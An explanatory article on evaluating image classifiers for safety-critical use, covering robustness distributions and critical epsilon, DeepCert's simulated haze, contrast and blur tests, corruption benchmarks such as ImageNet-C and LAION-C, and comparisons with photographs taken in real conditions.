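# Choosing image classifiers for safety-critical use: robustness evidence from whole datasets

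## What robustness over a whole dataset means

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each possible class, such as each speed limit that a road sign can show. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn to compute these scores from labelled training images. Engineers usually judge a classifier first by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered, labelled test images that it labels correctly.

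Clean accuracy does not measure how a classifier performs when the image changes. A network that labels a clear photograph correctly may mislabel the same scene in fog or through a greasy lens. Any such change is a perturbation, and robustness is the ability to keep the right label despite it. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns changes that an attacker designs to cause an error, from corruption robustness, which concerns changes with natural or technical causes. For a camera on a vehicle, the everyday concern is contextual perturbations, which are changes that the operating environment can produce, such as haze, blur or camera movement. However, most of the mathematics of robustness was developed for adversarial changes.

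### One image

Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, y for its correct class and f_i(x) for the score that the model gives to class i. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. A norm-bounded perturbation of level ε lets every one of them move up or down by at most ε, independently of all the others. (The L∞ norm measures the largest single movement, hence the name.) The model is locally robust at x up to level ε if

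f_y(x′) > f_i(x′) for every class i ≠ y and every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses essentially this definition. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) expresses the same condition as a margin. The smallest difference between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score, calculated as correct minus wrong over all wrong classes and all allowed images, must be positive. This is hard to check because the allowed set contains infinitely many images and computing the exact minimum is NP-hard, which in practice means that the work can grow extremely fast with the size of the network.

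For haze, only the set of allowed images changes. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, a method for testing and verifying classifiers under contextual perturbations, model uniform haze with one formula for every pixel:

x′ = (1 − t)·x + t·C

Here C is the colour of the haze and t represents its density. At t = 0 the image is unchanged, and at t = 1 it is a solid block of colour. Local robustness up to ε now means that the classifier gives the right label at every density t from 0 to ε. The allowed images form a straight line from the photograph towards the solid block, whereas the norm-bounded set fills a cube in 3,072 dimensions.

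Each kind of change therefore has its own scale for ε. White haze at t = 0.5 lifts a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.55, a change of 0.45, or about 115/255. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, report that publications on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, typically consider pixel changes of at most 10/255. An image with this haze lies far outside the cubes examined in those publications, so a proof about such a cube does not cover it.

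Raising ε adds images to the allowed set without removing any. A model that is not locally robust for an image at one ε therefore cannot be robust for it at a higher one, so every correctly labelled image has a single turning point. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, call this point the critical ε, the largest ε at which the label stays correct under every allowed change. The smallest change that makes the label wrong is just above the critical ε, in theory by a vanishing amount.

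### From one image to a dataset

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that network designers typically care about all the relevant images and their neighbourhoods rather than a single image. The natural step is to find the critical ε of each image in a dataset and look at the distribution of these values, called the robustness distribution.

Robust accuracy up to ε follows from it by counting. It is the share of the dataset that stays correctly classified under every allowed change from zero to ε, and an image meets that condition exactly when the model labels it correctly to begin with and its critical ε is at least ε. Hence

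robust accuracy up to ε = (number of images with a correct clean label and a critical ε of at least ε) ÷ (number of all images).

Robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals clean accuracy, and it can only fall or stay level as ε grows. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defined "adversarial frequency" as the share of images for which the nearest image that the model labels differently lies within distance ε. It also defined a severity, the average distance among those failing images, because two models may fail equally often but at different distances. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting the failing share against ε instead of reporting it at a single ε.

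The images that a model gets wrong from the start need a rule, and the literature has more than one. Göpfert and colleagues count them as failures at every level in their robustness curve, which therefore begins at the clean error rate. Their alternative, the margin curve, asks only whether the assigned label changes, so it begins at zero, and an image that the model labels wrongly but stubbornly passes as robust. Bosman and colleagues drop misclassified images from the distribution altogether. For a system that must act on every image it receives, both alternatives flatter the model. The formula above counts a misclassified image as a failure at every level, zero included. (Giving it a critical ε of zero would not do: it would then count as a success at ε = 0.)

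Accuracy at level ε, unlike robust accuracy up to ε, is the share of images labelled correctly when every image is changed at exactly level ε. This measure makes sense for haze, where a colour and a density determine one altered image, but much less for norm-bounded changes, where each level allows infinitely many. An image that is robust up to ε is labelled correctly at ε, so accuracy at a level can never be lower than robust accuracy up to that level. It can be higher, since a model may fail in light haze and recover in thicker haze. Paterson and colleagues found this with a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck. One of their networks labelled it correctly at a haze level of 0.05, as an automobile at 0.0723 and 0.15, correctly again at 0.18 and 0.2, and as a bird at 0.365. The image counts towards accuracy at level 0.2 but not towards robust accuracy up to 0.2, because a vehicle driving into the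 haze would have passed through the densities at which the label was wrong.

### Ten images, two models

Suppose an engineer has ten test images and two candidate models. In clear air, model A labels all ten images correctly and model B labels nine correctly. The critical ε values for haze are between 0.18 and 0.22 for model A's ten images, and between 0.55 and 0.65 for the nine that model B labels correctly. Assume for now that once a label turns wrong, it stays wrong as the haze thickens, so accuracy at ε equals robust accuracy up to ε.

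| Haze level ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| 0.3 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

A has higher clean accuracy than B. It also does better on the tenth image, where it tolerates haze of about 0.2 and B is wrong even without haze. An engineer who expects haze of up to 0.3 and checks only that image will choose A, which fails on all ten images at 0.3. Checking only one of the other nine images can also mislead. B tolerates about three times as much haze as A on each of them, but at a site where haze never exceeds 0.1, B makes one error in ten and A makes none.

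Without that assumption, A could classify two of its images correctly again at haze level 0.3. Its accuracy at that level would rise to 20%, but its robust accuracy up to 0.3 would still be zero.

With B's misclassified image counted as zero, the mean critical ε is about 0.2 for A and 0.54 for B. The mean therefore favours B at every site, even the one with thin haze, where A is the better choice. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) recommends the mean distance because a classifier that is robust to just below the tested level on every image and a classifier with no robustness at all both score 0% at that level. This is a sound objection to using a single fixed ε, but the whole curve, unlike the mean, shows how robust a classifier is at the level the system will have to handle.

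Real models also change rank as the allowed pixel change grows. Bosman and colleagues computed critical ε values for twelve networks that read handwritten digits. At a pixel change of 0.012, one network had a robust accuracy of 100% and another 93%; at 0.04, they had 49% and 66%. These figures exclude the digits that each network misclassified from the start. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10 by attacking the resulting models. The model trained on attacked images (adversarial training) had the lowest error at 1/255, 38%, and the highest at 8/255, 92%. They also proved that, for any two separate sets of levels, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust than the other at every level in the first set and less robust at every level in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 publications on adversarial robustness that they checked from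 three machine-learning conferences reported results for only one level.

In practice, too, which network looks more robust can depend on the image. Paterson and colleagues compared two small networks on speed-sign images. On one image, the first network lost the correct label at a haze level of 0.451 and the second at 0.225. On another, the thresholds were 0.592 and 0.752, so someone who looked only at that image would have picked the second network.

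### Bounds from testing and from proof

All of this assumes a known critical ε, but usually nobody knows its exact value. Testing gives an upper bound. A tester applies chosen changes and looks for a wrong label. If the search finds one at some level, the critical ε lies below that level, which is called the tested threshold. If it finds none, changes that nobody tried could still produce a wrong label. A proof gives a lower bound because it covers every allowed change up to some level, so the critical ε must be at least that high.

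The two can be far apart, as they are for the truck. Paterson and colleagues' test search starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and halves it repeatedly, keeping a level with a right label at the lower end and a level with a wrong label at the upper end. A search that ends at 0.365 must have found a wrong label at 0.5 and a right one at 0.25, after which it never tests below 0.25. A complete verifier, a program that given enough time either proves local robustness or returns a counterexample, found a failure at 0.0723. The tested threshold of 0.365 was a valid upper bound, but it was about five times too high.

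Wang and colleagues state the condition for an upper bound so that every change at or beyond it alters the label. No test can establish this, and readers should not assume it, because the truck was labelled wrongly at 0.0723 but correctly at 0.2. Beyond the upper bound, a correct label is no longer guaranteed, though some labels may still be correct.

Bounds on the thresholds of individual images give bounds on robust accuracy over the dataset. If attacks supply the thresholds, the robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a stronger attack lowers the reported figure and brings it closer to the true value. Counting only the images with a proof of robustness gives a lower bound, called the verified robust accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) accordingly treats true robust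 accuracy as a value inside an interval, which better verification can narrow.

The width of the interval depends mostly on computing time. Bosman and colleagues tested a fixed list of ε values. If the verifier proved robustness at 0.003 and found a counterexample at 0.005, the critical ε lay between them, and they recorded 0.003. The gap grew when the verifier ran out of time or memory on a value in between, which happened for 61 of 2,301 network-image pairs in their digit experiments. The share was higher for larger networks and harder images. Some published "lower bounds" are weaker than this. The CLEVER score, which Siedel and colleagues compared with their attacks, uses the slopes of the model's scores at randomly sampled points to estimate a safe distance, without a guarantee.

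Simulation tests need little enough computation to run on whole test sets, and they give accuracy at each level as well as tested thresholds. Photographs taken in real fog or poor light have no ε value, so they give accuracy in a condition and a check on whether simulated haze resembles real haze. Formal proofs give the lower bounds for pixel changes and, in some cases, for haze, blur and camera movement. Statistical methods estimate how often the model will fail in use, given an operational profile (the probabilities with which inputs and conditions occur there). A rare harmful change that would prevent a proof may add little to the estimated failure rate.

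## Tests with simulated haze, contrast change and blur

Finding a tested threshold for every image in a dataset requires a formula that produces haze at any chosen level and a rule for choosing which levels to try. DeepCert, the method of Paterson and colleagues, provides both. They designed it for engineers choosing among several classifiers, so it takes a set of trained models and a dataset of labelled images. It examines each model-image pair separately.

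### How DeepCert searches for a failure

For one model, one image and one kind of change, the search runs as follows:

1. Give the model the unaltered image. If the label is wrong, record a threshold of zero and stop.
2. Otherwise, start with the interval from 0 to 1.
3. Apply the perturbation function, such as the haze formula, at the level halfway along the interval. This produces a single altered image.
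4. Check the model's label for that image. A correct label makes the halfway level the new lower end of the interval, and a wrong label makes it the new upper end.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the interval is narrower than a chosen width.

Paterson and colleagues set the maximum width of the final interval at 0.002. Each round halves the interval, so the search needs nine rounds, which leave a width of 1/512, or about 0.00195. For example, a model might label an image correctly in all haze below 0.6 and wrongly from 0.6 upwards. The search then tests 0.5 (right), 0.75 (wrong), 0.625 (wrong), 0.5625 (right) and so on, and ends with an interval from 0.5996 to 0.6016. The upper end is the tested threshold. If the label is right at every level tested, the upper end stays at 1, the end of the scale, although no wrong label was observed there.

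Each pairing of an image with a model requires at most ten classifications, one for the clean check and one for each of the nine rounds. For the 4,110 test images and six models in the traffic-sign study below, the total is at most 246,600 classifications for each kind of change.

An engineer can plot accuracy against ε in two ways. The first is to measure accuracy directly at each level of ε. The second is to count the images whose tested threshold lies above ε. This takes less computation, because the search has already produced the thresholds, but it can give a different answer. For example, it would count the CIFAR-10 truck as correct at 0.15, where the network mislabelled it. The example code in *Contextual Robustness*, the documentation of the DeepCert toolset, loads a saved file of thresholds before it draws the accuracy plots, which suggests that it uses the second method.

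### The three formulas

In the haze and contrast formulas, x is one colour value (red, green or blue) of one pixel, between 0 and 1, and x′ is the value after the change. The haze formula is the one given earlier, with the density t now written as ε:

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C

A pixel on the red rim of a speed sign might have red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. White haze has C = 1 for all three colours. At ε = 0.3 the red value becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86, the green 0.44 and the blue 0.37. The pixel is paler, and its red value now exceeds its blue value by 0.49 instead of 0.7. White haze multiplies every such difference by 1 − ε, so at ε = 0.7 only 30% of the original contrast is left.

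The contrast formula is

x′ = (x − 0.5·ε) ÷ (1 − ε),

where any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. Paterson and colleagues introduce it as a model of compressed contrast, which can occur when a camera has a fixed aperture or a scene has an extreme range of brightness. For the middle tones, however, the formula does the opposite. At ε = 0.5, the values 0.4 and 0.6 move apart to 0.3 and 0.7, while 0.2 drops to 0 and 0.8 rises to 1. In other words, it stretches the contrast and clips both ends. This matches the authors' own description of the effect, in which bright parts become lighter and dark parts darker.

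The contrast results apply to harsh pictures with burnt-out highlights and solid black shadows, not to flat, washed-out ones. Of the three formulas, haze of a middle grey (C = 0.5) comes closest to producing a washed-out picture, and the contrast formula at the same ε exactly reverses it.

Blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it:

x′(i, j) = sum over k and l of α(k, l)·x(i + k, j + l)

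Here i and j are the pixel's position, and k and l run over a small square centred on it. The weights α follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve and add up to 1, so blur spreads brightness without adding any. For example, if the square is 3 by 3, with weights of 1/4 for the centre, 1/8 for each side and 1/16 for each corner, a single white pixel on a black background falls from 1 to 0.25, and its eight neighbours share the remaining 0.75. The level ε is proportional to the standard deviation of the curve, which determines how far the blur reaches. Paterson and colleagues do not give the constant of proportionality, so an engineer matching a blur of 0.7 to a particular greasy lens has to look it up in the code, which can be downloaded with the models from the DeepCert project page.

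### Results for speed signs and for CIFAR-10

Paterson and colleagues' first study used the seven speed-limit classes of the German Traffic Sign benchmark, from 30 to 120 km/h, with 11,220 training images and 4,110 test images. Their second used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class. Both sets contain 32 by 32 pixel colour images. Each study compared six networks, two at each of three levels of complexity. The simpler ones use only ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The most complex are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image and so can detect the same shape in different places.

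| Type of network | Speed signs: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ReLU only | 1A: 81.6%; 1B: 84.7% | 4A: 49.11%; 4B: 47.45% |
| Large, ReLU only | 2A: 86.8%; 2B: 86.6% | 5A: 53.20%; 5B: 53.04% |
| Convolutional | 3A: 98.8%; 3B: 98.4% | 6A: 84.07%; 6B: 85.17% |

On clean speed signs, model 3A has an accuracy of 0.988 and model 3B 0.984, a difference of about 16 images out of 4,110. 3A stays ahead through much of the haze range, until 3B overtakes it at about ε = 0.7. If the expected haze is thinner than that, the haze results give no reason to replace 3A, but 3B's higher accuracy under contrast change does.

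The ranking of the simpler networks changes at much lower levels of degradation. Model 2A has the best clean accuracy of the four, classifying about eight more images correctly than 2B, but its accuracy falls so fast that others do better in even a little haze. Model 2B holds up fairly well in haze but poorly under contrast change, so its haze curve would be a bad guide to its performance at a site with harsh sunlight.

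At ε = 1, every sign is the same solid rectangle. Both convolutional networks label that rectangle as 50 km/h, so each must end at an accuracy of 18% (750 of 4,110 signs). Accuracy at the far end of a haze curve therefore reflects a model's default guess more than its robustness.

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks start more than 30 percentage points ahead of the others and keep a clear lead under most conditions. The best model changes as haze increases, but only blur above 0.7 puts both convolutional networks below the simpler ones. This reversal is much harder to attribute to chance than the one between 3A and 3B because the lead that disappears is so large. It may happen because convolutional networks rely more on fine detail, which blur removes, but Paterson and colleagues did not test for a cause.

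These comparisons are possible because simulation changes one thing at a time. The hazy sign differs from the clear one only in haze, so any change in the label is due to the haze. Every model is also tested on the same images at the same levels, which is hard to arrange with photographs of real weather. DeepCert also keeps the altered images that caused errors, and Paterson and colleagues used them to show each class of sign at the average level at which model 3A misclassifies it. A road engineer can look at such a picture and judge whether haze that thick ever occurs on the road, without knowing what ε means.

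### Corruption benchmarks

Most published figures for this kind of robustness come from corruption benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of altered images. The model for nearly all of them is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose 15 types of corruption in four groups:

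- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types has five fixed levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. Researchers may train their models on other data but should not use these corruptions, since the aim is to test how well a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

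The score compares a model with AlexNet, an early image network from 2012. For one type of corruption, the corruption error is

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities).

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error (mCE), usually written as a percentage, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error on each type by AlexNet's, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. They do this because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides the object more often than a change of brightness does.

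ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, but its clean error was also much lower than AlexNet's, at 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a relative score that subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. By that measure, robustness had slightly declined from AlexNet to the ResNet family. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images. The relative score is useful for research into what makes networks robust, but someone installing a system should care more about the errors it will actually make. A model with high accuracy on clean images can still be the better choice even if its accuracy falls steeply on corrupted ones.

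Newer benchmarks extend the list of corruptions in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C̄ adds ten, and ImageNet-3DCC has twelve that account for the scene's three-dimensional layout. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses all three benchmarks to test a method for making networks more robust. Researchers have also applied corruption tests to particular uses, such as diagnosing disease in mango leaves in *From Code to Field* (2025).

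*uTHCD-C* (2026), a test of nine network designs on handwritten Tamil characters, shows that high clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness to corruption. Two small networks, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, had clean accuracies above 97% but the worst corruption scores, 1.55 and 1.85, against 0.75 for the best network, ConvNeXt. These scores are relative to VGG16-BN, which is set to 1, so they are not comparable with the AlexNet-based figures. Scores also varied considerably over five rounds of training and testing. EfficientNet, at 0.91 ± 0.16, is not clearly better than the reference, but the gap between ConvNeXt and MnasNet is far too large for this variation to explain.

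ImageNet-C is also dated. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note that many current models are trained on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and JPEG artefacts. A high score may then show only that a model was trained on images with the same corruption. The researchers easily found such images in LAION, one of these collections. They also measured the statistical distance between sets of images, and ImageNet-C was much closer to LAION (about 40) than their own benchmark was (about 70). LAION-C uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures, scattered stickers and overlapping geometric shapes.

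The two benchmarks ranked 40 models in noticeably different orders. Li and colleagues report a Kendall's τ of 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings. Leaving ties aside, this means that 17% of model pairs are ranked in opposite orders on the two benchmarks.

If a site is known to have haze, the buyer wants a model that learned from hazy pictures and works in haze. That training is a problem when someone uses the model's ImageNet-C score as evidence that it will cope with conditions nobody has thought of.

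### What one average score hides

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy when corruptions occur with their real-world frequencies. The mCE instead gives each of the fifteen corruption types equal weight. No camera is affected by frosted glass, snow and pixelation equally often, so this weighting does not match the conditions in which any system operates.

In their table, ResNet-18 has a better mCE than VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9), so a buyer who reads only that column will choose ResNet-18. In fog, however, VGG-19 has the lower corruption error, 75 against 78. Much of ResNet-18's advantage comes from pixelation, where it scores 80 and VGG-19 scores 102, and this is of little use to the operator of a foggy harbour with a high-resolution camera.

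Two of the models that Li and colleagues tested have average accuracies on LAION-C that differ by only 0.6 points. The benchmark was designed to be large enough for differences of about 3 points to be statistically significant, so this difference is too small to be meaningful.

| Distortion | BEiT-v2-L | ViT-B-AugReg |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 52.4% | 46.4% |
| Vertical lines | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| Glitches | 63.2% | 62.0% |
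| Luminance checkerboard | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 11.8% | 42.4% |
| Stickers | 43.8% | 17.6% |
| Average | 47.7% | 47.1% |

If half of the images at a site have a distortion like the geometric shapes, and each of the other five distortions affects a tenth, BEiT-v2-L's expected accuracy is 0.5 × 11.8 + 0.1 × (52.4 + 44.8 + 63.2 + 70.2 + 43.8), or about 33%, and ViT-B-AugReg's is about 45%. If stickers are the common problem instead, BEiT-v2-L's expected accuracy is 46% and ViT-B-AugReg's is 35%. Which model is more accurate therefore depends on how common each distortion is at the buyer's site, and the published average contains no information about that.

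Dividing by a reference model's error rate introduces a distortion, because the same improvement counts for more on corruptions where the reference makes fewer errors. Suppose the reference has an error rate of 40% under one corruption and 90% under another. A model that cuts its error rate by four percentage points improves its score by 10 points on the milder corruption but by only 4.4 on the harsher one. The score also does not show the model's actual error rate. ResNet-50's score of 57 for brightness means that it made 57% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it mislabelled 57% of the images.

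Averaging over severities can also hide a failure. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer written questions about images, therefore reports other figures from its 133 corrupted settings, including the largest drop in accuracy, the share of settings in which the drop exceeds a tenth of the clean accuracy, and the largest drop at low severity. The last figure may be the most revealing for a safety-critical system, because light corruption is probably the kind that affects a camera most often and that an operator is least likely to notice.

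Choosing corruptions for the intended use can bring a test closer to the buyer's conditions. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a list of corruptions and a description of each of six fields of use, such as driving or satellite imaging. They asked it ten times which corruptions were relevant and kept those it chose more than half the time. These included simulated cloud for satellite images and grid distortion for manufacturing. Of the three image models compared, CLIP was the most robust on average, but SigLIP had better relative robustness in some fields.

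The selection is sensible, but it relies on a language model's estimate of what is plausible rather than on frequencies measured at a site. Koddenbrock and colleagues also offer a score that needs no labels, the share of images whose predicted label changes under corruption. It is convenient where labels are expensive but, like the margin curve, it gives a model credit for wrong predictions that stay the same under corruption.

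### Levels, combinations and realism

ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five fixed severities, which leaves gaps in the range of visual change it tests. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much visual information each altered image had lost, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They divided the scale into 40 steps and counted a step as covered if it contained at least 20 images. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions they examined, coverage ranged from 33% of the scale for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness.

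For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images in the lower half of the scale, so it compares models mostly in heavy noise. When Shen and colleagues tested the whole range, the ranking of some models changed. A network called SIN was more accurate than its variant SIN_IN_IN on the ImageNet-C noise images, but less accurate over the full range. They weight all levels equally by default, but note that a tester can choose other weights, for example more for heavy snow if the system will work in the Arctic.

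DeepCert tests each image at nine levels across its whole scale. However, Shen and colleagues point out that the same setting of any such parameter can affect two images very differently, and this applies to DeepCert's ε. Extra brightness, for example, makes an object harder to see in a bright picture but easier to see in a dark one. Testing a finite set of levels also cannot rule out a failure between them, as the truck example showed.

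When a camera is moving, haze or brightness changes from frame to frame, and the predicted label may switch back and forth. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure this instability. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly at each step, and the score is the share of steps at which the label changes. A model can do well at five fixed severities and still be unstable between neighbouring frames.

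At the highest severity levels, the original label may no longer apply. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses ImageNet-C in a study of how models represent images, leaves out the highest severity because the corruption often obscures the object. In LAION-C, the strongest sticker setting covers about 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that models which still answer correctly rely on the background. To check that the distorted images contained enough information to classify, they trained one model further on the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so most of the failures came from the model rather than the images. This result supports the benchmark, but a classifier that recognises road signs from their background is unsuitable for use on a road.

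The lack of combined changes is a larger gap. DeepCert and ImageNet-C both apply one kind of change at a time, whereas a vehicle on a winter evening may encounter fog, poor light and a dirty lens together. (ImageNet-C has one unplanned exception, because its images are lightly compressed JPEG files and the noisy ones therefore have slight compression damage too.) Combinations are left out partly because testing them takes much more work. Fifteen corruptions at five severities make 75 settings, but pairs of different corruptions at those severities make 2,625.

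Only a test of combined changes can show their effect on a classifier, because the results for each change cannot simply be added up. Grey haze at ε = 0.5 followed by DeepCert's contrast change at 0.5 gives back the original image, so two changes that each cause errors can cause none together. In the opposite order, the contrast change clips the bright and dark parts of the image first, and the haze cannot restore them. Other pairs may well cause more errors than either change alone.

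The realism of the images is also uncertain. DeepCert applies haze uniformly across an image, regardless of distance, while ImageNet-C adds a different random fog cloud to each image. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) regards synthetic corruptions as effective stress tests but criticises benchmarks for usually grouping them by benchmark design rather than by how a camera forms an image.

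Image generators offer a more lifelike alternative. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, a program that produces pictures from written descriptions, to create scenes with gradually increasing snow, rain, fog, smog, dust or sandstorm, and with eight changes of artistic style. For each class and each kind of change, they trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's parameters. Multiplying the snow adjustments by a larger number, for example, makes the snow heavier. They applied the adjustments only after the early steps of generation, which set the picture's layout, so that the object kept roughly the same place and shape.

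Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and recorded the first scale, or strength of shift, at which each one failed on each image. This measure is similar to a tested threshold. Failures built up gradually in snow, while most failures in the cartoon style came at about the same scale. For some shifts, the classifiers' rankings changed with scale. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a series of patches) did better than the other designs at low scales and worse at high ones. Dünkel and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report accuracy at several scales instead of a single figure.

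The generator used to make lifelike pictures sometimes produces one in which the object is no longer recognisable as its class. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter to remove such pictures, but human viewers found that about 1% of those remaining still did not show the right class. They acknowledge that the generator may change other things along with the snow, so the snow is not always the cause of a failure. They also note that classifiers may respond differently to generated images than to real photographs.

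## Tests on photographs taken in real conditions

Simulated haze helps an engineer choose a model only if the models that do well on it also do well in real fog, and the same applies to rain, darkness and a change of camera. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) made an early large comparison of simulated and real changes, testing 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. The simulated changes included 38 kinds of corruption and several adversarial attacks. The real changes were seven natural distribution shifts, which are sets of unedited photographs that differ from the original test set in how people collected them. ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure that produced the ImageNet test set, ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and four of the seven sets consist of video frames.

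Models with higher clean accuracy nearly always had higher accuracy on the new photographs too. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy expected from the model's clean accuracy

The expected value comes from a line fitted to models trained without special attention to robustness. As with the relative corruption score, a model may do better than another on this measure and still make more errors.

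Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05. Training on much larger datasets was the main thing that helped, but in the best case it cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so a weak correlation with it is little evidence of whether performance in simulated fog predicts performance in real fog. Taori and colleagues also averaged over many corruptions, and found that some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked the differences between datasets better than others.

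### Driving scenes in snow, fog and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared simulated weather with real weather. They scored models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, on both Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity and ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets in fog, rain and snow and at night. The models perform segmentation, which means they label every pixel (road, car, person) instead of giving one label to the whole image.

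| Real photographs | Simulated change | Correlation of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| All ACDC conditions | Mean of 15 corruptions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Fog | Frost | 0.680 |
| Night | Brightness | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. The rows for single conditions matter more when choosing a classifier for a particular site. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in real scores that the simulated scores account for, which is about 75% for snow but only 12% for fog. Simulated frost predicted real fog better than simulated fog did, but this could be a coincidence, since nobody would have chosen frost before seeing the results. The poor result for night is less surprising because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

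Simulated snow gave the closest match, although Agnihotri and colleagues remark that it looks different from real snow to a human observer. Most checks of realism test only whether a simulation looks right, which is separate from whether it ranks models correctly. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), people judged the new fog simulation more realistic than an older one in 93% of 440 comparisons. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow until selected appearance statistics fall within the range of real weather photographs. According to its documentation, this does not check whether robustness rankings carry over.

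The overall correlation of 0.759 does not contradict the 0.24 of Taori and colleagues. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and a generally better model tends to score higher on both tests, which raises the correlation. A buyer already knows each model's clean accuracy, so the simulated test is useful only if it adds information beyond that.

### The same pictures through a real camera

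Rephotographing existing pictures allows a fairer test because the subject stays the same while the light and camera change. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, which contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 images shown on a screen. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) added ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains 192,000 photographs of 1,000 images taken under six lighting arrangements. These images were presented as objects that emit no light. The table gives accuracy with the camera on automatic exposure.

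| Model | Original images | Photographs of a screen | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 21.9% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1% | 62.0% | 33.6% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% |

ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B3 have almost the same accuracy on the original images, but their accuracy differs by 21 points on the photographs of a screen. SwinV2-B is more accurate than EfficientNet-B3 on the original images but slightly less accurate on both sets of photographs.

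The camera settings mattered as much as the choice of model. ResNet-50 scored 32.1% on the screen photographs with automatic exposure. It scored 78.6% when Baek and colleagues took each picture at 27 manual settings and kept the shot on which the model was most confident. A real-world accuracy figure therefore applies only to the combination of model and camera tested, and an engineer who replaces the camera, or even changes its exposure program, needs to test again.

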